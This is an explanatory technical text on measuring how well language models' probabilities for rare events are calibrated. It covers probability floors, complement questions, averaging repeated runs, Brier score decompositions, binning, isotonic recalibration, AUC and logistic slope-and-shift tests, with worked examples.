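Evaluators usually replace an answer of exactly 0% with a small minimum, or floor, because 0% has no finite log-odds and gets an infinitely bad log score if the event happens. The floors vary widely. Jhang used 0.5% in an analysis of log-odds. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used one in a million when comparing models' probabilities with exact ones.

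A high floor has the same effect as whole percentages. With a floor of 1%, a correct forecast of 0.1% becomes ten times too high. The floor is meant to protect the log score, but it can do more harm than a forecast that is too low by the same factor. If the true chance is 0.1%, raising the forecast to 1% worsens the expected log score by 0.0067 per question, while lowering it to 0.01% worsens it by only 0.0014. The log score penalizes a forecast that is far too low heavily only when the event happens, which is rare at these probabilities.

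Any floor on the model's probabilities should be well below the smallest probability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators should choose the floor before they see the outcomes and apply it after the model has answered, so that they keep the original answers. If the prompt forbids answers below 1%, they can't find out later which smaller probabilities the model would have given. Reporting how many answers the floor changed, and how many of the corresponding events happened, lets readers judge whether it affected the result.

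### Asking about the event and its complement

Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models on 60 scenarios, such as whether someone would pass an exam. They asked for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure, and usually averaged five to ten runs. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. For 14 models, the average total was 4.2 to 16.6 percentage points too high. Claude Opus 4.6 fell short by 5.1 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 7.7.

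Cho and Koshiyama subtract a model's probability of failure from 100, then subtract the result from its probability of success. They interpret a positive difference as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. But this difference equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it stays the same if success and failure are swapped. A positive difference therefore can't show that a model favours good outcomes. It could equally come from overestimating failure, or from giving too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 57% for success and 56% for failure, which Cho and Koshiyama themselves describe as inflation of both.

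For long shots, a tendency to overestimate the named outcome would matter more than optimism, because it could be mistaken for favourite–longshot bias. Cho and Koshiyama's results don't show how large the effect is for small probabilities, because they chose scenarios with reasonable answers between 20% and 80%. Its direction is also hard to predict for a new model. In their comparisons of models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants, the total fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs.

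Suppose a model gives an event a 4% chance and, in a separate conversation, gives its complement 98%. The second answer implies 2% for the event, so the two estimates average 3%. If the model adds one point to any outcome that the question names, averaging removes the error. But averaging does not correct hedging. A model that hedges by turning 3% into 5% and 97% into 95% gives answers that add up to 100%, so the pair looks consistent.

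Rounding limits the method too. If a model habitually writes 95% for anything nearly certain, its answer about the complement implies 5% for every long shot. Decimals therefore matter as much at 99.6% as at 0.4%. Both versions of the question should also have the same background text. When Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of context, GPT-5.4's average estimate differed by about 20 points between favourable and unfavourable sentences.

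A consistency check can give different results depending on whether the questions share a conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked three models groups of related questions about future events and checked whether the probabilities added up correctly, whether a broader event was at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When each question had its own conversation, the models broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios in nearly every comparison. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in about 10% of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one.

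Better consistency doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts. If the conversation already contains the model's 4% forecast for an event, the model can subtract that from 100% to get the chance that the event won't happen, without reconsidering the event. Separate conversations are therefore better for detecting errors. A shared conversation is useful when someone needs a consistent set of forecasts, such as the chance of a default within one, two and five years.

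### Combining repeated answers

The same prompt can produce different probabilities on different runs, and for long shots the method of combining them can change the result by a factor of two or more. Suppose three runs give 1%, 1% and 10%. Their plain average is 4%. To average in log-odds, convert each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), take the mean, and convert back:

1. The log-odds are −4.60, −4.60 and −2.20.
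2. Their mean is −3.80.
3. The corresponding probability is 1/(1 + *e*^3.80), or about 2.2%.

The median is 1%, so the same three runs can give a forecast of 1%, 2.2% or 4%, depending on how they are combined. If the model had answered in the form "1 in N", the runs would be 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and averaging N would give 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Evaluators who use that format should convert the answers to probabilities before averaging.

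Whether or not the event happens, the average Brier score of the individual runs equals the Brier score of their plain average plus the variance of the runs. In this example, the variance is 0.0018, so the 4% forecast scores 0.0018 better than the runs do on average. That doesn't make 4% the best forecast, because a single high run dominates the plain average. This hurts the forecast if the high probability came from a misreading of the question, but helps if it came from an important piece of news.

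In log-odds, the distance from 1% to 10% equals the distance from 90% to 99%, so averaging runs in log-odds gives one high run less influence on a long shot than a plain average does. Run-to-run noise can itself look like a favourite–longshot bias. If the noise is symmetrical in log-odds, the plain average of a long shot will be too high, and averaging in log-odds avoids that error. But the log-odds average is very sensitive to answers near zero. Runs of 0%, 2% and 2% average to 1.3% if the 0% is raised to a floor of 0.5%, and to 0.35% if the floor is 0.01%. The median is 2% with either floor.

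Asking for several estimates in one response takes less compute than repeating the whole prompt. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang found that requesting five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points in all 15 model setups tested. The problems had no known correct probability, so the result doesn't show that the less extreme answers were more accurate.

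Jhang's paper on multi-estimate elicitation did use problems with known answers, and found that asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for estimates alone. An added error of that size would be nearly as large as a 3% forecast itself, although most of the correct answers in these tests were well above the long-shot range. Once a model had produced weighted estimates, using the weights instead of a simple average changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the harm seems to come from asking for weights. The five estimates also influence one another, because the model writes each one after seeing those before it.

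Separate runs are therefore the safer choice, and the median is a reasonable default when zeros or stray high answers are common. An evaluator can find which method works best for a particular model by comparing them on resolved questions kept out of the final test. The final results apply to the whole procedure, so a calibration test of ten averaged runs doesn't show how far to trust the single number a user gets by asking once.

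## Splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination

A Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so a poor score doesn't tell an evaluator which of them is at fault. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His formula divides the score into three terms:

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

Reliability (REL) is the part of the score due to miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution (RES) is how much the model lowers the score by sorting questions into groups with different outcome rates, so higher is better. Uncertainty (UNC) is the Brier score a model would get by always stating the base rate, and it depends only on the questions.

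### Deriving the formula

Start by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Suppose a model gives the probability *p*ₖ to *n*ₖ of the *N* questions, and a share *r*ₖ of those events happen. Each event that happened costs (1 − *p*ₖ)² and each of the others costs *p*ₖ², so the group's average score is

*r*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)² + (1 − *r*ₖ)*p*ₖ² = (*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² + *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)

We used the same identity to show that the Brier score is proper, but here the group's observed rate replaces the forecaster's belief. The first term on the right is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed rate. The second is the Brier score the model would have got on the group if it had stated the observed rate.

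Next, average over the groups, giving each a weight *w*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*N*:

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² + Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)

The first sum is REL. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), a meteorologist named Sanders had already got this far before Murphy. The second sum still mixes the difficulty of the questions with the model's skill at sorting them. To separate those, write *b* for the base rate, which equals Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ. The spread of the group rates around it is Σ *w*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *b*)² = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ² − *b*², and therefore

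Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ) = *b*(1 − *b*) − Σ *w*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *b*)²

Here *b*(1 − *b*) is UNC and the last sum is RES.

We can check the decomposition with Model B from the first section. Its 1,000 forecasts of 5% were off by three percentage points and its other 200 forecasts were calibrated, so its REL is (1,000/1,200) × 0.03² = 0.00075. Its RES is 0.0045 and UNC is 0.0475. The Brier score is therefore 0.00075 − 0.0045 + 0.0475 = 0.04375, which matches the rounded 0.0438 in the earlier table.

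Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a shorter way to calculate the same numbers. The method scores three sets of forecasts on the same questions: the original forecasts, recalibrated forecasts that replace each group's stated probability with its observed rate, and forecasts that give the base rate for every question. REL is how much recalibration improves the score, RES is how much the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate, and UNC is the base rate's own score. The method also works with other scores, including the log score.

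*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that RES is also the variance of the recalibrated forecasts. A model that gives every event the same probability has only one recalibrated value, so its RES is zero.

### Two models on 10,000 long shots

Suppose two models answer 10,000 questions, each about one possible event. Of the 1,000 riskier events, 11% happen, and of the other 9,000, only 1% happen. In total, 110 + 90 = 200 events happen, a base rate of 2%. Model C separates the two groups perfectly, but it assigns a probability of 20% to each riskier event and 5% to each of the others. Model D assigns 2% to every event.

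| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.1 × 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.00225 | 0 |
| RES | 0.1 × 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00090 | 0 |
| UNC | 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.01960 | 0.01960 |
| Brier score | 0.02095 | 0.01960 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.01870 | 0.01960 |

Model C has a worse Brier score than a forecaster who knows only the base rate, even though its forecasts contain all the available information about these questions and Model D's contain none. Replacing C's 20% forecasts with 11% and its 5% forecasts with 1% would give it a better Brier score than D. Someone who has to use the forecasts as stated still gets a better Brier score from D.

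UNC is the same for all forecasters who answer the same questions, so any difference between their Brier scores must come from REL and RES. Miscalibration makes Model C's score 0.00225 worse and discrimination makes it 0.0009 better, so the score is 0.00135 worse overall. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the same subtraction to divide an AI agent's advantage over the market into parts due to resolution and reliability.

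A low RES can mean that the model failed to use available evidence or that there was none to use. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates these cases by comparing the recalibrated forecasts with the true chance given all the available evidence. It splits the score into three terms: miscalibration, information the forecaster lost, and uncertainty that nobody with that evidence could remove. These are 0.00225, zero and 0.0187 for Model C, and zero, 0.0009 and 0.0187 for Model D. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term. On real questions nobody knows the true chances, and the best available substitute is a strong reference model, which may have failed to use the same evidence.

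### Small values and missing signs

Model C sorts 55% of the events that happened into a tenth of the questions, but its RES is only 0.0009. RES cannot exceed UNC, which is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.0196 when 2% do. On long shots, most models have a RES far below UNC, because even in the riskiest group they can identify, most of the events usually don't happen.

Changing the base rate while keeping the model's skill fixed shows how strong this effect is. Model C gives its higher probability to 55% of the events that happen and 9% of those that don't. With the same two percentages and a base rate of 50%, its RES would be 0.061, about 67 times its value at the low base rate. Dividing by UNC only narrows the difference, because Model C's RES is 5% of the maximum at the low base rate and 24% at the high one. RES values are therefore comparable only between models that answered the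 same questions. They also need more than two decimal places, since Model C's RES at the low base rate would otherwise round to 0.00.

REL doesn't show the direction of an error, because it squares each gap. Model C assigned 20% to events that happened 11% of the time, which is hedging. If it had assigned 2%, the error would have been overconfidence, but the gap would still have been nine points and REL would have been the same. To show the direction, an evaluator has to report each group's stated probability minus its observed frequency alongside REL.

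Model C's forecasts average 6.5% and the base rate is 2%, so they are 4.5 points too high on average. The square of that gap, 0.002025, is 90% of the model's REL. Lowering its two probabilities by 4.5 points, to 15.5% and 0.5%, would therefore remove that share. The other 10% arises because the error is not the same size at both probabilities.

RES doesn't depend on whether a model gives the higher probabilities to the riskier questions. Suppose Model C had stated 5% for the riskier questions and 20% for the safer ones. The groups would still have outcome rates of 11% and 1%, so RES would still be 0.0009. Only REL would change, rising to 0.033. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes RES as rewarding forecasts that are larger, or merely different, when the event happens.

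### What bins hide

The formula is exact when all the forecasts in a group state the same probability. Language models reuse a few round numbers so heavily that an evaluator can often group answers from single runs by their exact values. Averaging several runs, or getting a model to use decimals, produces too many distinct values for that. Evaluators then usually sort the forecasts into ten bins of equal width, which puts every forecast below 10% in the same bin.

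That can hide everything a long-shot test is meant to measure. Suppose a model gives 1% to 9,000 questions and 9% to another 1,000, and the events happen at exactly those rates. A second model assigns the same probabilities at random, so 1.8% of the events happen in each group. With a single bin from 0 to 10%, both models have an average forecast of 1.8% and an observed rate of 1.8%, so both have a REL and a RES of zero.

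| | Accurate model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| REL and RES with one bin | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| REL and RES by exact value | 0 and 0.00058 | 0.00058 and 0 |
| Brier score | 0.01710 | 0.01825 |

UNC is 0.01768 for both, so with one bin the three terms add up to neither model's Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing:

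Brier score = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, averaged over the bins. WBC is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within each bin, averaged in the same way. WBV is 0.00058 for both models. WBC is 0.00115 for the accurate model, whose higher forecasts go with more events, and zero for the random one. Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific and found that, with only a few bins, the usual three-term formula overestimated the true Brier score by up to 25%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov state the three-term formula for binned forecasts, but it is exact only if the forecasts in each bin are identical.

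Researchers disagree on where the leftover terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to RES, because a simple recalibration can't remove them, and the combined term changes much less with the number of bins. Siegert's score differences include them in REL. Each choice gives a wrong result for one of the two models above. Adding the leftovers to RES gives the random model a RES of −0.00058 and a REL of zero, as if it were perfectly calibrated. Adding them to REL gives the accurate model an impossible REL of −0.00058. Siegert takes a negative REL to mean that the binned correction made the forecasts worse, so the evaluator should drop the correction and treat the original forecasts as calibrated. This restores the right values for the accurate model.

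Spacing the bins evenly in log-odds is one way to avoid much of the trouble. Boundaries at 0.15%, 0.45%, 1.4%, 4%, 12% and 28% are roughly even on that scale, and they avoid the round numbers that models often output. If a boundary were at exactly 5%, the result would depend on which bin the 5% forecasts were put in. These bins separate 1% from 9%, but the lowest ones may contain very few forecasts.

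The other option is to give each bin about the same number of forecasts, while keeping identical forecasts together. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows that with a fixed number of bins, the estimated rates generally stay biased however large the sample. With equal-count bins, the ideal number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, which suggests roughly ten bins for 1,000 forecasts. That is usually too many for long shots, because at a base rate of 2% each bin would hold only two events on average. The number of events should therefore limit the number of bins.

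The choice of bins affects the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the calibration of 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins, and the three plots looked very different. Fixing the bins before seeing any outcomes at least prevents an evaluator from choosing bins that make the model look better.

### What small samples add

Even good bins inflate REL when they contain little data. If a bin's true rate is *t*, its observed rate varies around *t* with a variance of *t*(1 − *t*)/*n*ₖ. Because REL squares the gap between the forecast and observed rates, this random variation increases it on average. After weighting by *n*ₖ/*N*, each bin adds *t*(1 − *t*)/*N* to the expected REL. The number of forecasts in the bin cancels out, so every additional bin adds more error.

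Random variation also inflates RES, because it pushes the groups' observed rates apart. If an evaluator tested Model C on 100 questions instead of 10,000, with ten of the riskier kind, its expected REL would rise from 0.00225 to 0.0033, and its expected RES would double from 0.0009 to 0.0018. Even a model with no skill has a positive expected RES. If 1,000 questions have a base rate of 2% and a model scatters them at random over 20 equal groups, its expected RES is 19 × 0.0196/1,000, or 0.00037. Model C's RES, from sorting the questions perfectly, was 0.0009, so the unskilled model would score about two fifths as much.

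In the extreme case, every forecast has a different value, so each group contains one question and has an observed rate of 0% or 100%. "Recalibration" then replaces every forecast with its outcome. REL equals the Brier score, RES equals UNC, and any model appears to discriminate perfectly.

Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, warns that a decomposition calculated this way overstates how good the forecasts would be after recalibration. Siegert's example suggests how large the problem can be. It uses 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before, grouped into five bins of four to eight. Replacing each forecast with its bin's observed rate improved the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.116, while recalibrating with a smooth curve with only two fitted parameters improved it to 0.128. REL was 0.022 with the bins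 and 0.010 with the curve, and much of that difference is probably due to overfitting in the bins.

The standard correction subtracts an estimate of the extra variation. For REL, it subtracts *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1) from each group's squared gap. The correction works on average, but it can still be well off in any single long-shot test. For example, a group of 50 forecasts with a true rate of 1% has no events about 60% of the time, and the formula then subtracts nothing. The corrected REL can also be negative, which is best read as no sign of miscalibration.

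Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, propose a decomposition with smaller biases and show that no version can remove them completely. They also show that small samples make REL too high and UNC too low on average, but can bias RES in either direction. RES comes out too low for a model that sorts events almost perfectly, because its RES is then close to UNC. Long-shot forecasts are rarely that good, so their RES usually comes out too high.

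Fitting the recalibration on some questions and scoring it on others gives a less biased estimate of what recalibration would gain. This leaves fewer questions for each step, and both sets need enough events.

### A rising curve instead of bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-picked bins with a method they call CORP. It estimates how often events happen at each stated probability, on the single assumption that the rate never falls as the stated probability rises. The procedure that fits the curve has the descriptive name "pool adjacent violators":

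1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and find the observed rate at each value.
2. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower observed rate than the one before it, merge the two groups and use their combined rate.
3. Repeat until the rates never fall.

Suppose a model's forecasts on 1,000 questions turn out like this:

| Stated | Questions | Events | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
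| 1% | 400 | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 300 | 9 | 3% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% |

The rate drops from 3% to 1% between the second group and the third, so the method pools them into one group with 11 events in 500 questions. It then calculates the terms as differences between scores, as Siegert does, using the fitted rates as the recalibrated forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues call these terms miscalibration (MCB) and discrimination (DSC). Here MCB is 0.00006 and DSC is 0.00013. The four separate groups gave a REL of 0.00011 and a RES of 0.00018. Both terms are smaller after pooling because the method treats the drop as chance and no longer counts it.

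When the observed rates already rise from group to group, MCB equals REL and DSC equals RES. The terms always add up exactly to the score and are never negative. In simulations, the CORP curve came closer to the true rates than equal-width or equal-count bins did at every sample size Dimitriadis and colleagues tried.

CORP also handles the version of Model C that mixed up the two kinds of question. The model's observed rate falls from 11% at a stated 5% to 1% at a stated 20%, so CORP merges all the forecasts into one group with an observed rate of 2%, and DSC is zero. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that the fitted curve becomes flat where the true curve would fall. A DSC of zero is reasonable for a model that ranks events backwards, although an evaluator willing to reverse the ranking could still use the information. Plotting the raw group rates next to the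 curve shows where this flattening has occurred.

The Niamey rain forecasts include a real example of a forecast like Model C. The ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. A reference forecast built from past weather scored 0.234. The ensemble had a higher DSC than the reference, 0.044 compared with 0.032, but its MCB was 0.066. If both had been recalibrated, the ensemble would have scored 0.200 and the reference 0.212. With only 86 forecasts, both recalibrated scores are too optimistic and the gap between them is uncertain.

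CORP removes the choice of bins, but it still fits the curve to the same outcomes used to score the forecasts. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that forecasts recalibrated this way have zero calibration error on the data used for the fit. Because the curve is fitted to those outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated model will normally have an MCB above zero. If none of the events with the 300 lowest forecasts happened, the fitted curve puts all of them at 0%, which should not be used as a forecast.

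An evaluator can check whether an MCB is larger than chance would produce by treating the stated probabilities as true, simulating a few thousand sets of outcomes from them, and calculating the MCB of each set. An observed MCB higher than 95% of the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same idea to draw a band around the diagonal of their calibration plots, where a calibrated model's curve should usually stay. Their version assumes independent outcomes, so the band is too narrow when several questions are about the same election or war.

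*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends comparing many models at once by plotting DSC against MCB, with lines joining the points that have equal scores. In its example of solar flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). The plot shows that Dublin discriminated better (DSC of 0.052 against 0.035) but was less well calibrated (MCB of 0.034 against 0.007). Anyone ranking language models could use the same plot to find those worth recalibrating.

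### AUC and its limits

The most common measure of discrimination is AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

Model C assigned a 20% probability to 55% of the events that happened and to 9.1% of those that didn't. If we pick one event of each kind at random, the chance that the one that happened has the higher forecast is 0.55 × 0.909 = 0.50, and the chance of a tie is 0.46. AUC counts a tie as half, so Model C's AUC is 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73. Model D's forecasts are all tied, so its AUC is 0.5.

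AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Doubling all of Model C's probabilities, or recalibrating them correctly, leaves its AUC at 0.73. AUC can therefore show whether a model ranks likelier long shots above less likely ones, even if its probabilities are badly scaled. But a high AUC is no evidence that events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time.

Unlike RES, AUC doesn't shrink when events are rare. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that AUC stays the same when the base rate changes, provided that the distribution of forecasts doesn't change either for events that happen or for events that don't. This makes AUC easier to compare across sets of questions, but it can mislead readers about how useful a warning is. If the base rate in the example fell from 2% to 0.2%, Model C's AUC could still be 0.73, but only 1.2% of the events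 in its riskier group would happen, compared with 11% before.

AUC doesn't show in which range of probabilities a model separates risks well, either. A model that separates 0.1% risks from 1% risks can have the same AUC as one that separates 5% risks from 20% risks, although only the second may matter to someone deciding whether to buy insurance. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) repeat David Hand's objection that AUC implicitly weights different decision thresholds, and that these weights depend on the model's own forecasts, so AUC evaluates two models by different standards. They suggest replacing it with DSC, which also doesn't depend on the scale of the forecasts but always measures how much they would improve on the base rate after recalibration.

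DSC is tiny for long shots, so there is a case for reporting AUC alongside it. AUC needs an error bar, whose width depends mainly on the number of events that happened. With 200 events among 10,000 independent questions, the standard error of Model C's AUC is about 0.018. With 20 events among 1,000, it is about 0.056, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.84.

### Starting from the outcomes

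Murphy's formula groups events by their forecast probability and uses how often the events in each group happened. An evaluator can also group events by outcome and compare the probabilities the model gave to those that happened and those that didn't. Both views come from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which Murphy and Robert Winkler made the basis of a general framework in a 1987 article. Pohle credits that article with shaping how meteorologists evaluate forecasts.

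For long shots, starting from the outcomes has the advantage that it needs no bins.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability for the 200 events that happened | 13.3% | 2% |
| Average probability for the 9,800 that didn't | 6.4% | 2% |
| Brier score on events that happened | 0.758 | 0.960 |
| Brier score on events that didn't happen | 0.0059 | 0.0004 |

Model C did better on the events that happened and worse on those that didn't. Its overall Brier score is 0.02 × 0.758 + 0.98 × 0.0059 = 0.02095, as before. Prati and Johari show that the two separate scores, like AUC, don't depend on the base rate. They are useful only as a pair, because neither is a proper score by itself. A model could get a perfect score on the events that happened by giving 100% to everything.

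A decomposition by the psychologist Frank Yates, from 1982, builds on the same comparison. It writes the Brier score as

UNC + (variance of the forecasts) + (average forecast − *b*)² − 2 × (covariance of forecasts and outcomes)

For Model C, this is 0.0196 + 0.002025 + 0.002025 − 0.0027 = 0.02095. The covariance measures discrimination and is negative for a model that ranks events backwards. It equals UNC multiplied by the difference between the first two rows of the table, which is 6.9 points for Model C.

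The covariance depends on the scale of the forecasts, however, which makes it a less pure measure of discrimination than RES or AUC. Recalibrating Model C would reduce its covariance from 0.00135 to 0.0009 without changing what it knows. Yates also divided the variance of the forecasts into the minimum needed to produce the observed covariance and an excess, which Merkle and Hartman describe as noise. That description doesn't suit long shots. By this measure 95% of the variance in Model C's forecasts is excess, yet they contain no noise, since they follow the true risk exactly. The excess arises because most events in the riskier group still don't happen. (Real noise in the stated probabilities lowers RES and tends to raise REL.)

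### Mixed topics

A model can improve its score on all these measures by giving higher probabilities to topics with higher base rates. Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions about bond defaults, 1% of which happen, and 1,000 about ministers resigning, 15% of which happen. A model states 1% for every default and 15% for every resignation. It doesn't distinguish risky borrowers from safe ones, or ministers likely to resign from the rest, so within each topic its RES is zero and its AUC is 0.5. But on the pooled questions, its RES is 0.0049 and its AUC is 0.74, slightly higher than Model C's.

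A test of general forecasting might reasonably reward a model for knowing that resignations are more common than defaults, although anyone could look up the two rates. The pooled figures don't show whether the model would help someone choose between borrowers.

The wording of the questions can have an even larger effect. If we reword half of the 10,000 long shots from before to ask whether the event will *not* happen, Model D states 98% for those and 2% for the rest. The base rate becomes 50%, and D's RES rises from zero to 0.23 and its AUC from 0.5 to 0.98, although D is no better at telling which events will happen. A good test includes favourites as well as long shots, so it has the same problem. The evaluator therefore has to calculate discrimination separately for the long shots, and identify them by something such as a market price or a historical frequency rather than by the model's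 own forecast or the outcome.

Merkle and Hartman met these difficulties in a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, with questions ranging from elections to epidemics. Since "yes" had no consistent meaning across questions, they recommend repeating the decomposition with the answers matched up in many ways and averaging the results. Competitors also updated their forecasts daily, so a question open for months could have outweighed dozens of short ones. Their version of the formula replaces the count in each group with a sum of weights, so that every question counts equally. The same weighting suits a test that asks a language model for a new forecast every day.

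When topics have different base rates, the simplest remedy is to compare events only within the same topic. An AUC that counts only same-topic pairs is above 0.5 for the model, as it should be. For RES, the evaluator can use each topic's own base rate as the reference forecast instead of the overall base rate. Siegert recommends a demanding reference of this kind and demonstrates its effect with forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score designed for quantities instead of yes/no events. Resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 when the reference changed from the historical distribution of temperatures to a forecast based on the previous summer, while reliability stayed the same.

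Calibration can also look better in a pooled sample than it is on any single topic. Suppose a model gives a 5% probability to each of 500 possible defaults and 500 possible resignations, and 1% of the defaults and 9% of the resignations happen. Its pooled forecasts match the outcomes exactly, but its probabilities for defaults are five times too high. Checking each topic separately reveals the error, though the estimate for defaults would rest on only about five events.

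## Telling a longshot distortion from noise

If events a model gives a 5% chance happen 2% of the time, the cause may be hedging, a lean towards "yes" or answers that vary at random. REL is the same size in each case. A straight line fitted to the log-odds can separate hedging from a lean towards "yes", provided the sample includes favourites. Detecting the random variation usually takes repeated runs.

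### The slope and the shift

The test is a logistic regression of outcomes on stated log-odds:

log-odds that the event happens = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds

A calibrated model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) applies the same regression to prediction-market prices, using the slope *b* to tell whether prices are too compressed or too extreme and the shift *a* to measure a general lean towards one answer. Here is how often events would happen under each pattern:

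| Pattern | *a* | *b* | Stated 5% | Stated 50% | Stated 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0 | 1.3 | 2.1% | 50% | 97.9% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.7 | 11.3% | 50% | 88.7% |
| Tilt towards "yes" | −0.5 | 1 | 3.1% | 37.8% | 92.0% |
| Tilt towards "no" | 0.5 | 1 | 8.0% | 62.2% | 96.9% |

The sign of *a* is easy to misread. A negative *a* means events happen less often than the model predicts, so its probabilities are biased towards "yes".

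*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) used this regression to correct four models' forecasts of whether 675 cancer trials would run to completion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, had a Brier score of 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have scored by always stating the base rate. Fitting the line on each half of the trials and applying it to the other lowered the score to 0.148. AUC barely changed (0.767 before, 0.755 after), so the model had ranked the trials fairly well but given probabilities that were too extreme.

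Fezzi first moved answers of 0 and 100 to 0.5% and 99.5%, and the choice of floor affects the slope, *b*. If every answer were 0 or 100, moving them to 0.01% and 99.99% instead would cut *b* by 43% without any change in the model's answers. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves out near-certain contracts, where tiny price changes become large changes in log-odds. A long-shot test can't leave out near-certain forecasts, because it is meant to check them. It is better to repeat the fit with several floors and see whether the slope stays about the same.

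### Why long shots alone are not enough

The 5% forecasts that come true 2% of the time fit a pure shift (*a* = −0.95, *b* = 1) and a pure slope (*a* = 0, *b* = 1.32) equally well. Other forecasts would have to decide between them:

| Stated | Rate if the cause is a shift | Rate if the cause is the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 95% | 88% | 98% |

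The two explanations imply nearly the same probabilities for long shots but differ by ten percentage points at 95%. With 1,000 long shots whose log-odds are spread around −3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of *b* is about 0.2. Adding 1,000 equally extreme favourites reduces it to about 0.04.

The favourites have to be new forecasts, not the existing ones flipped so that a 5% forecast of "yes" also counts as a 95% forecast of "no". Including the mirror image of every forecast makes the data set symmetrical, which forces *a* to zero. Any tilt towards "yes" then shows up in the regression as hedging.

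Asking the model about the complement in a separate conversation does add information. A model that shifts every log-odds up by 0.95 would turn a true 2% into 5% and a true 98% into 99.2%, for a total of 104.2%, while a hedging model's two answers would still add up to 100%. The tilt can vary, however. When Cho and Koshiyama analysed how far such pairs departed from 100%, the model accounted for 35% of the variance and the scenario for another 24%, so a single *a* describes only the average tilt.

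In a sample of long shots, *a* is also an extrapolation, because it describes what happens at a stated 50%, far from any of the data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reports a second intercept, fitted with the slope fixed at 1, which shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. This second intercept is the better summary when the sample has no favourites, although it can't show why the forecasts are off.

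### Probability-weighting curves

Psychologists and economists often describe the same distortions with a probability-weighting curve, which runs from the true chance to the weight people give it. The curve that Snowberg and Wolfers fitted to racetrack bets, exp(−(−ln *p*)^α) with α = 0.928, is Prelec's version. To compare it with the straight line, the line has to run in the same direction, from true chance to stated probability, which turns its slope into 1/*b*. If both curves turn a true 5% into 6.3%, *b* is 1.09 and the rest looks like this:

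| True chance | Prelec curve | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 1.62% | 1.45% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 49.1% | 50% |
| 95% | 93.8% | 93.7% |

A test would need an enormous number of questions to distinguish the two curves at probabilities above 1%. The choice between them matters more for rarer events, where they differ more.

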